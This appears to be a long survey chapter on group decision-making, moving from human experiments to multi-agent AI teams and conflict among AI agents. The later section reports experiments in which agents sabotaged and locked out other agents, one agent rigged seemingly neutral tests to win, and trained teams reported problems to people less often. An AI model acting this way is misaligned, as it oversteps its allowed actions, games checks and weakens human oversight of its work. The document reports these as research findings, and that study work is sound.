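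One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. If all four know it, the chance that someone mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If only one person knows it, the chance is 30%. So even if nobody hides anything, the group will mainly discuss what everyone already knew. People also tend to argue for the candidate they preferred at the start, and they may trust a fact less if nobody else can confirm it.

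Later studies support this result. In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups, and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. Experiments have also found some remedies. Groups discuss more unshared facts if everyone knows who is the expert on what, and they solve more hidden profiles if they believe that the problem has a correct answer.

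This kind of miscoordination weakens one argument for groups, because dividing knowledge among several people gives a team no advantage if its members don't share what they know. A single person who reads all four lists does not have this problem.

### Crowds that can see each other's guesses

Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, tested what happens when people see each other's guesses. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and paid them for accurate answers to questions such as how long the Swiss-Italian border is. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's guesses, and some saw neither.

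The students who saw others' guesses became more confident and their guesses grew more alike, but the crowd's average did not become significantly more accurate. Someone who asked such a group for advice would find twelve confident people who agreed, and might not realise that the group knew no more than before.

The students' individual guesses did become more accurate on average. The identity behind Page's diversity prediction theorem implies that if the variance of the guesses falls and the crowd's squared error stays the same, the average individual squared error must fall by as much as the variance. Sharing guesses can therefore reduce people's average error without making the crowd's estimate more accurate.

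Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that social influence can also improve a crowd's estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online, put them into networks of 40, and had them estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. In decentralised networks, each person saw the average guess of four others and could then revise their own. The crowd's average became more accurate, even though the guesses became more alike. In centralised networks, everyone saw the guess of one central person, and the crowd moved towards that guess whether or not it was closer to the truth.

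The decentralised crowds improved because people with more accurate guesses revised them less. Suppose the true number is 100 and three people guess 100, 140 and 180, an average of 140. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, they reach 130, 140 and 150, and the average stays at 140. But if the first moves only 10% of the way, the second 40% and the third 60%, they reach 106, 140 and 144, and the average falls to 130.

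The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Lorenz had only twelve groups and could easily have missed a modest improvement. Becker's result depends on accurate people being more stubborn. This is plausible when people guess the number of sweets in a jar, since someone who has estimated carefully has a reason to stick to the answer. It is less plausible when the people who are most wrong are also the most certain. The jury theorem's assumption of independence is therefore sufficient for a wise crowd but not always necessary. A crowd that copies one prominent person is at greater risk of error than one whose members all influence each other a little.

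### Contributing to a common fund

So far, everyone in the group has wanted the same result, but work is tiring, and a member may prefer to leave it to the others. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, 47 teams of up to 32 people mapped the effects of a disaster. People in teams put in less effort than people who worked alone, but the largest teams still achieved more than the same number of independent workers because they collaborated more.

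Economists study this temptation with public-goods games. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money per round and chose how much to put into a common project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the group earned 1.6 but the giver got back only 0.4. The payoffs form a four-person prisoner's dilemma. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps everything while the others give everything, that person gets 44 and the others get 24. If nobody gives, each keeps 20.

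The students played six rounds like this and six in which they could punish each other after seeing what everyone had given. A player could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not gain if the offender gave more later. A selfish player would therefore never punish, and a selfish player who expected no punishment would never contribute.

Eighty-four percent of the students punished someone at least once, and they mostly punished people who had given less than average. In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the students gave at least 15 of their 20 units, while about three quarters gave 5 or less in the last round without it. In an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter, some groups stayed together for ten rounds. When members of these groups could punish each other, more than 80% of them gave everything in the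 final round.

The students policed each other, as honeybee workers do. But the bees benefit individually from policing, whereas the students paid to punish strangers, and many said that free riders made them angry. Such policing depends on people directing their anger at free riders.

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. People in Boston and Nottingham rarely punished anyone who had given more than they had, but people in Athens, Muscat and several other cities often did. Some of this was probably revenge by free riders who suspected the generous members of having punished them. The average contribution with punishment ranged from 18 units in Boston to about 6 in Athens. People punished cooperators more often in societies where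 the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar offences.

The power to punish can support cooperation or undermine it. Punishment also uses up money. In Fehr and Gächter's game, each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from the person punished, so the group lost 4 in total. If a free rider gains 12 by keeping everything, the others need to spend at least 5 to make that unprofitable, and the group loses 20 each time.

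### Short games and lasting institutions

Experiments like these are good at showing causes. When the same people give more as soon as they can punish, the new rule is very likely the reason. But a game that lasts an hour can be misleading about whether a rule is worth having. In 2008 Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50. The cost of punishment outweighed the gains from cooperation in the short games, but in the long ones the groups with punishment ended up richer, because after the early rounds the threat was usually enough to keep people cooperating.

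Real institutions also let people choose whether to join. In an ordinary public-goods game, players can't leave a bad group or expel a bad member. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people choose between a group with punishment and one without it before each of 30 rounds. At first only about a third chose the group with punishment. By the end nearly everyone did, since those who had moved there were earning more.

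The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared land and water for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. An official counted the cows and fined anyone who broke the rule. Unlike students in a laboratory experiment, the villagers had made the rules themselves and could change them. In the communities that lasted, first offences usually brought small fines, and people had an easy way to settle disputes. Both are sensible precautions against the revenge that ruined cooperation in some of Herrmann's groups, but her cases cannot show which mattered more, because nobody assigned these precautions to villages at random.

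## Controlled comparisons of one AI agent with a team

Experiments with AI agents can be much stricter than experiments with students or villagers. A researcher can build a team and a lone agent from the same model, give them the same task and tools, and count every word they read and write. Many comparisons have still been unfair because the team called the model far more often. Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds call the model ten times, and researchers often compared them with one agent that answered once. If the team does better, the cause may be the discussion or just the extra calls.

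Self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one, improves on a single answer without any discussion between agents. A compute-matched comparison therefore gives a single agent the same amount of computation as the team, and the agent can use it to sample more answers or think for longer.

### What a discussion costs

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many separate answers one discussion could have paid for. The unit of cost is the token, a word or word-fragment that a model reads or writes. An ordinary answer costs the tokens of the question plus the tokens of the reply. Let r be the reply's share of that cost, K the number of agents and T the number of rounds. Each agent reads the question and writes a reply in every round, which costs as much as KT ordinary answers. After the first round, each of the K agents also reads the latest replies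 of the K − 1 others, and each of those replies adds r. The total is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

If five agents talk for two rounds and r is 0.5, this is 10 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20. The fair rival for this team is a vote among twenty separate answers. Larger teams and longer discussions soon cost much more (again with r at 0.5):

| Agents | Cost of two rounds, in single answers | Cost of three rounds, in single answers |
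|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 35 |
| 10 | 65 | 120 |

The total amount of text the agents read grows roughly with the square of the team's size, as does the number of links in a group of equals. If the agents reread the whole discussion in every round, the amount also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Besides tokens, a team may use more money, time or outside tools, and an experiment can rarely make all of these equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for deciding what a comparison can show. To show that a team is better, an experiment must give the baseline at least as much of whatever resource is being measured. To show that the team has no advantage, it is enough for the baseline to do equally well with the same amount or less. For example, if a discussion uses the same resources as twenty answers but does worse than a vote among five, there is no need to test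 a vote among twenty.

A researcher who tries twenty ways of organising the agents and reports only the best can also mistake chance for a real advantage. In a simulation where no team had a real advantage, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that this practice wrongly certified a winner 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a procedure that took the search into account.

### Can agents learn anything from each other?

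*PACE* gives a short proof that if all the agents have read the same evidence, their messages cannot add to it. The messages come only from what the agents were given and from chance, so an ideal reasoner who already had the evidence would learn nothing about the answer by reading them.

When evidence is split among agents, they may need to communicate to do better than guessing. Suppose three agents each see a different one of three coin tosses and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. An agent who knows only one or two of the tosses has a 50% chance of being right, but if all three share what they saw, they can be certain.

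Language models are not ideal reasoners, and one agent may point out something in the evidence that another overlooked. Discussion can therefore help even when all the agents have the same evidence. But the proof shows that it can then help only as a way of thinking more, which a single agent can also do.

Discussion can make agents less accurate too. Suppose that in each round an agent with the wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. If 60% of the agents start out right, the share rises to 66% after one round, because 12% of the agents improve and 6% get worse. If 90% start out right, it falls to 84%, because few agents are left to correct and many can be misled. The break-even point is

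0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

This model assumes that the chance of switching does not depend on how many of the others are right. It still illustrates why discussion may help weak agents and harm strong ones.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested both kinds of evidence on a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, where every agent had the same information, five agents that debated for three rounds were right 56.7% of the time. A vote among sixteen separate answers was right 58.1% of the time and used about 30% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. But the debaters ended up unanimously wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, so their agreement was a much less reliable sign that they were right.

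The test of split evidence was a hidden profile like the one that most groups of students failed. All five agents saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six other facts that favoured the right one. Agents that debated chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four candidates. All five debaters mentioned every private fact they had in only 6% of cases. When five agents with the same partial information voted without debating, they were right 7.7% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the debate.

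Teams built from better models can be better at pooling divided information. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, with the decisive facts divided among them. Groups built from the model Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups built from the other models. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Split evidence is therefore a reason to use a team only when it is impossible to give one agent all the facts.

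### Debates against votes

Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Yixuan Li compared debates with votes in *Debate or vote* (2025). In their experiments, five agents answered a question separately and then debated it. According to the figures in *PACE*, averaged over fourteen combinations of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among the five initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, and the debates were right 71.5% of the time. The vote also took less computation than the debate because it needed only the debate's first step. So the gain came from having five answers, and the discussion then reduced accuracy by about three percentage points on average.

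Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected results from nine published studies, including this one, covering 516 team configurations. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single agent that could sample several answers or had a matched budget. Teams beat a single answer in 123 of the comparisons, but in 53 of these they were no longer ahead once the single agent could sample several answers. Teams did worse on average in all eight studies that used sampled or matched single agents. In the ninth, which compared teams and single agents at roughly similar cost, teams did better by 2.0 points.

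The average depends heavily on which studies it includes. Six of the nine were designed to question the benefits of teams, and one of them supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Where experimenters matched a particular resource, teams were only 1.2 points behind. The audit is good evidence that many reported advantages of teams come from extra sampling, but it does not measure how often a well-chosen team would win.

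Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, most directly test how a single agent compares with a team when both can do the same amount of thinking. They used questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding a museum's architect, then the architect's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The teams included debaters, agents with different roles, and workers who each did one step and passed on the result.

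With a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for much reasoning, debating teams were right 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 29.0%. At 500 tokens, the single agents were slightly ahead, with 39.0% against 38.0%. Tran and Kiela found that across the larger budgets, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it.

Tran and Kiela's explanation is that a message can lose information but cannot add any. If a worker reads ten documents and passes on a summary, the next worker learns at most what was in the documents. A single agent can go back to the documents themselves. But a model may overlook a fact in the middle of a long text or get distracted by irrelevant material. They therefore expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of the text it is given, because a worker who reads only one document may find a fact that the single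 agent missed.

### Financial analysis and Minecraft

Multiple-choice questions and quizzes may be unfair to teams, because they offer little work to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of practical, multi-step tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In the other three, they reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or did some of both. The study tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total number of steps as the single agent it was compared with.

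| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but the results varied very widely. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 63.1% of the time, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read the news about a merger while a second read the companies' official filings and a third looked at the effects on their operations, without waiting for one another.

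The steps in each Minecraft task had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up took no time, and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Performance fell most, by 70.0%, in teams whose agents worked separately. The program combined these agents' results without a vote, so the fall provides little evidence about self-consistency, which relies on voting.

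Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. An agent that already does well leaves less to improve, while the overhead of coordination remains. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the table shows exceptions on both sides. Teams of debating equals improved on single agents by 5.6% in office work, where single agents already scored well above the threshold. An orchestrator made results 19.2% worse on command-line work, even though single agents scored well below the threshold there. With only six sets of tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high starting score from the effect of the task itself.

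Their statistical model, which includes the threshold, picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations it had not seen, compared with 20% for random choice. It was much worse at predicting the actual scores, explaining only about 37% of their variation. The strongest models in the main experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. If newer models succeed more often on their own, the threshold suggests that teams will now help on fewer of these tasks, but will help on harder ones instead.

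They also analyzed the text the agents produced to estimate how much extra work failures caused. By this measure, errors spread 17.2 times as much in teams of separate agents as in a single agent, but only 4.4 times as much in teams with an orchestrator, which could catch mistakes before combining the results. Teams of separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, on an average of 63.0% of tasks compared with 53.4%.

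### When agents can build on each other's discoveries

A team can also be beneficial without dividing the task. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), identical agents each worked on the whole problem, with no assigned roles and no orchestrator. They posted their results and failures to a shared log and adopted another agent's approach only if it clearly scored better.

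One experiment compared communicating agents with separate ones on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. A team of five communicating agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 8.0% of the games, while the best of five separate agents finished 2.2%. It took 33 separate agents to match the team. The team produced nearly twice as many tokens as the five separate agents, but the 33 separate agents needed almost five times as many as the team.

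One game shows the effect most clearly. In 64 attempts, no single agent ever finished it, but teams of five did so 65% of the time. The researchers then gave one agent as many moves as the whole team had, and it still did far worse. When they instead made the five agents share the moves normally available to one, the team did worse than a single agent. The agents had to explore enough by themselves before they had anything to share. (The researchers ran these extra tests on only two games, both of which they already knew to favour teams, and most of the 25 games were too hard for any of their agents.)

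Another task was to write a program that packs shapes made of squares, like the pieces in Tetris, into as small a rectangle as possible. The first agent in a team of three suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most squares already in the rectangle, but its program was too slow to be useful. The second read the suggestion, wrote a faster version from scratch and found a way to try every orientation of each piece. The third added a bonus for touching the sides of the rectangle. Their program filled 94.5% of the space on average, which beat the previous record of 89.4%. The best of 60 single agents reached 88.3%, although the 60 together had as many hours of work as the 20 teams.

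These agents could build on each other's work because they could see whether it was good. The game showed when a player had reached a new level, and a scoring program measured each packing. On command-line tasks without a reliable measure of progress, two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues think the lack of such a measure may explain why debates often fail. A debater who hears a different answer has to judge it by how convincing it sounds, and may give up a better answer of its own.

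### Hundreds of agents with six hours to work

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger teams on five of the hardest tasks in a programming benchmark. The agents had to recreate large programs, such as the video software FFmpeg, without seeing the original code or using the internet. The teams had no orchestrator, because one agent would have struggled to direct so many others. Each agent chose a piece of work, announced it, did it, checked the result and added it to the shared program.

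| Agents | Share of tests passed after six hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% |
| 8 | 20.68% |
| 32 | 26.52% |
| 128 | 28.78% |

More agents clearly helped, but they used much more computation. In six hours, 128 agents can do up to 768 hours of work. A single agent would need 32 days to do that much, and with that time it might well get further than it did in six hours. The experiment gave every team the same time but not the same computation, so it cannot show that 128 agents use their computation better than one. It does show what a large team can do before a deadline. On one task, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, 128 agents had passed more than 30% of the tests after half an hour. Eight agents needed an hour and a half, and the single agent had not got that far after two hours. Using eight times as many agents, 1,024, raised the final result on this task from 50.94% to 55.06%.

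Agents in such a large team have to fit their work together, which not all models can do. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in twelve hours. Groups of 80 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents and 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but finished few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflicts by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, regardless of the model or whether the agents had a boss.

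### Training a team to beat the clock

Most teams consist of models trained to work alone. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, which share files and a message board. During training, every copy received the same reward, based on the team's result, and a time limit encouraged the copies to work in parallel.

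The researchers compared the full team with a single agent, with a single agent that had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the team, and with eight agents that worked separately before another copy of the model chose the best answer. These are four of their results:

| Task | One agent | Team with eight hires | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Best of eight separate agents |
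|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Finding facts on web pages | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

The team did much better than one agent on proofs, but this advantage almost disappeared when the single agent could think for as long as the team. Across the benchmarks where the team beat a single agent, letting that agent think longer recovered about four fifths of the gain. The team kept a clearer lead on professional tasks, which it could divide. Separate attempts worked best for finding facts, where one of eight agents often found the right answer and the copy that chose among their answers could recognise it. The full team usually gave no benefit on programming.

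The team's main advantage was speed. Across twelve benchmarks, it did about as well as a single agent using the same number of tokens, but in a third of the time. A difficult proof took the team 48 minutes and the single agent 132. Eight separate agents took almost twice as long as the team, because the slowest had to finish and then an answer had to be chosen. The researchers calculated these times from the agents' logs and fixed processing speeds, so server load would not affect them. Hiring and planning also take time. In a test modelled on one Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 5.5, the team did worse than a single agent when both had three minutes for research, but better when they had five, ten or twenty.

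Teams that could hire only four agents solved 45.2% of the proofs, more than the teams with eight. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) found in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. But total token use rose with each increase in team size they tested, and these measurements do not show which size built the best applications.

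Training seems to matter a great deal. Zarov and colleagues' own model did better in the organisation than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, but two other models they put into the same organisation each did worse than alone on 12 of 16. The researchers point out that the other models may have been unfamiliar with the software. By the end of training, the teams formed by Zarov's model used more computation for communication and were more likely to have a lead engineer, whose work the others followed and built on. Training for results also made the agents less likely to report problems to people in two of three test scenarios.

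### Looking for security flaws

Some searches divide so easily that agents hardly need to communicate. Anthropic used two methods to look for security flaws in open-source software. In one, agents worked separately, each searching a part of the code that researchers had assigned. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look, and reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were real and new.

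With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with three for the separate agents. But the researchers had confined the separate agents to the main directories, while the coordinated agents could search anywhere and found roughly half of their flaws outside those directories. Within them, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

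So most of the coordinated agents' apparent advantage may come from their freedom to look in easier places, which the researchers could also have given to the separate agents. The coordinated agents used that freedom well, building their own tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. But they missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so anyone who wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both methods.

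### A debate inside one model

A single model can also argue with itself, and Evans and colleagues think that some already do. This has a practical advantage over a real team because the model can use the same notes for every side of the argument. It doesn't have to summarise anything for other agents or send each reply to several readers.

Tran and Kiela provide some indirect evidence on whether separate agents add anything to this. One of their team designs reasons step by step like a single agent, but a different worker does each step and passes a message to the next. With 500 thinking tokens, these teams were right 37.6% of the time on average, slightly less than the 39.0% for single agents.

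They also told some single agents to look for ambiguities in the question, propose several interpretations and choose one before answering, which resembles a small internal debate. This often helped the Gemini models on one set of questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.3% with 500 tokens. On the other set, the same model's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%. Averaged over all models and questions, the instruction lowered accuracy from 39.0% to 36.6%. Considering more possibilities leaves less thinking for the most likely one, and it can lead the model to abandon a correct answer, as a debating team can.

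A simulated critic is also less independent than a separate one, because the model has already written an argument for the first answer, and everything it writes next depends partly on that argument. A fresh copy that sees only the question may avoid a slip in the first copy's reasoning, but it will not avoid a misconception that both copies share.

### When a team is worth its cost

Saving time is often the best reason to use a team. Suppose a job takes one agent twelve hours. Planning and final assembly take two of those hours, and only one agent can work on them. The team can divide the other ten hours equally, but each agent spends 15 minutes communicating with each teammate.

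| Agents | Hours until the job is finished | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 15 |
| 6 | 4.92 | 19.5 |
| 12 | 5.58 | 45 |

In an invented example, four agents are the best choice for someone who needs a result in six hours. Six would finish only 20 minutes earlier, and twelve would take longer than four and do three times as much work. One agent is the best choice for someone who can wait until the next day. Measured results follow a similar pattern. The organisation in *Avalon-M1* had no clear advantage in accuracy over a single agent with the same number of tokens, but it finished much sooner. A job that would take one agent several years may be feasible only with a large team. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI had around 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem.

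None of this helps if the work cannot be divided. In the example, if all twelve hours had to be done in order, every extra agent would only add messages. A manager can often tell in advance which case applies. Three company reports can go to three readers, but the second half of a proof may depend on how the first half turns out. Even then, agents can try different approaches at the same time, which is worthwhile if they have a reliable way to test which one is working. A test that takes a few seconds to run can save hours of argument. The single agent should have the same test in any comparison, since a team that can test its answers will easily beat a single agent that has to guess.

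A team is necessary when no single agent is allowed to see all the evidence. For example, two hospitals might want to find out which treatment works best without sharing patient records. Each can use an agent that reads its own hospital's records and shares only the totals. But the hospitals are also rivals, so an agent that serves one of them may have a reason to hide a bad result. In nearly all of these experiments the agents shared a goal, so when an agent left out a fact, it did so by mistake.

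## Experiments on conflict, collusion and conduct among AI agents

Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents that faithfully serve rival users may still come into conflict. Researchers have begun to test what agents do in that situation, and whether agents behave well when they all have the same goal.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model, for up to four hours per run.

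With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own work, and their methods grew more aggressive.

A run could end with one agent winning by force, usually by locking out the others, or with all but one giving up and refusing to escalate. The three agents could also agree on a truce, or still be fighting when time ran out. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

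Agents that end in a truce may have behaved badly earlier. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked out the others before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action more quickly.

Agents that made a truce had usually realised that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one of these runs, the agent writing in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. That agent won, and the losers gave up their own instructions. The losers kept the deal, so the commitment problem that Powell describes did not arise. But the agents had settled a question among themselves that a person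 should probably have decided.

The orders made some conflict unavoidable, because at most one agent could succeed. Dividing them among three agents also hid the contradiction, which a single agent with all three orders would probably have noticed at once. But the orders did not require sabotage, and how severe the conflict became depended heavily on the model. An obvious next test is to tell the agents about each other from the start.

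### Fishing in a shared lake

Agents can also come into conflict without contradictory orders when they use the same limited resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a set of games about this problem. In one game, agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit. In the other games, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share the burden of pollution.

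The standard game has five agents and lasts twelve months. If each catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the group catches 600 tons in a year. If each catches 15 tons, only 25 remain, which grow to 50. The next month they try to catch 75 tons again, which empties the lake and brings their total catch to 125 tons.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a Qwen model play these games without communicating. Agents that only reasoned about what to do next kept the resource going for an average of 26.5% of the twelve rounds. Predicting what the others would do raised this to 32.2% with one method but lowered it to 16.4% with another. With the second method, the pollution game collapsed in the first round every time. Prediction can backfire because an agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its share first.

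Yuan and colleagues then told each agent to work out from the shared situation how the whole group should divide the resource, and to take only its own share. The resource lasted for 85.2% of the rounds, and the agents' total gain rose from 155 to 400, even though they still could not communicate or punish anyone. Much of the original failure therefore came from poor reasoning about the group, which better instructions could improve. But this remedy depends on every agent following it, because a single agent that takes everything can ruin the resource for all.

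It also relies on the agents never making a serious mistake. In a longer version of the pasture game, half of the runs had collapsed by round 12. The agents usually divided only the half of the pasture that would grow back, but on one occasion they divided all of it, and the pasture could not recover.

Groups did worse as Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents from 5 to 100 while keeping the resource the same size. With 50 agents, groups using their method still lasted for more than half of the game, while every other method had almost completely failed. With 100 agents, the sustainable share is half a ton each, but the game allows only whole tons, so half of the agents have to catch one ton and the other half nothing, which is very hard to arrange without communicating.

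This experiment does not separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of scarcity, because each added agent leaves less for the rest. One common mistake, however, was to ignore the number of agents and ask for half of the resource, which would be right only for an agent fishing alone.

The choice of model also matters. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested groups of five agents with a shrinking resource. Under the same arrangement, Qwen 3.5 Flash groups lasted an average of 2.8 of the twelve rounds, while Sonnet 4.5 groups lasted 10.8. Putting a dictator in charge did not always help. Haiku 4.5 groups lasted 3.6 rounds under a dictator and 7.8 under the other arrangement, although the margins of error overlap.

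*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, a prompt that tells agents how much each can sustainably take and warns that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more. Agents then don't have to work out the limit themselves, so the prompt should help those that fail to think ahead, but not those that understand the danger and take too much anyway.

### Too many agents for too few places

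A shared resource can also fail because too many agents want it at once. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them, like cars looking for a charging point. If there was room for everyone who tried, they gained a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, those who stayed away gained the point.

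Each agent used a small, old language model to predict how many would try next, based on the numbers from recent rounds. Johnson then added features one at a time: different models, a simple way of learning from results, and a tendency to form groups with similar agents. The populations with the most features almost never overloaded the resource when it had room for more than about half of the agents, but they overloaded it more often than the simplest population did when it had room for fewer.

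This happens because agents that act alike cause large swings in demand. The seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent acting alone, and a group of three fits when there are four places but not when there are two.

With only one place, the population with all the features overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. In the simplest population, each of the seven agents tried with a fixed probability, here one in seven. The chance that none of them tries is (6/7)⁷, or 34%, and the chance that exactly one tries is 7 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁶, or 40%, so they overload the resource only 26% of the time.

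This comparison is weaker evidence against intelligent agents than it seems, because whoever sets the probability to one in seven has to know how many places and agents there are, and the other agents knew neither. Telling agents how much room there is might therefore help more than replacing them with simpler ones. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Johnson had programmed the tendency to form groups. But Johnson cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and did worse than the small models.

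Johnson also reports that some individuals profit while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their model's forecast won 84.2% of the time. But the resource had room for everyone who tried to use it in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least about nine tenths of those wins came from staying away while too many others tried. These agents avoided a loss but rarely used the resource.

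### Agents that act alike

Copies of a model tend to act alike even when they have a lot of freedom. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a programming project at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. When it asked agents to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems although they could have warned each other.

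Such habits can do harm. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Each tried to get ahead by repeating its requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

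Hammond and colleagues list this kind of sameness among the factors that can cause agents to fail together. The problem requires many agents, but it arises because they share the same model and similar instructions. A thousand drivers with slightly different habits would not all choose the same side street.

A very small difference between agents can be enough to fix this. In another of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, two agents had to collect eight coloured balls without communicating, and neither got a ball if both reached for the same one. Both had instructions to divide the work sensibly. With identical descriptions and no randomness in their answers, they completed the task in 0.7% of attempts. When one had the label "leader" and the other "follower", they always completed it.

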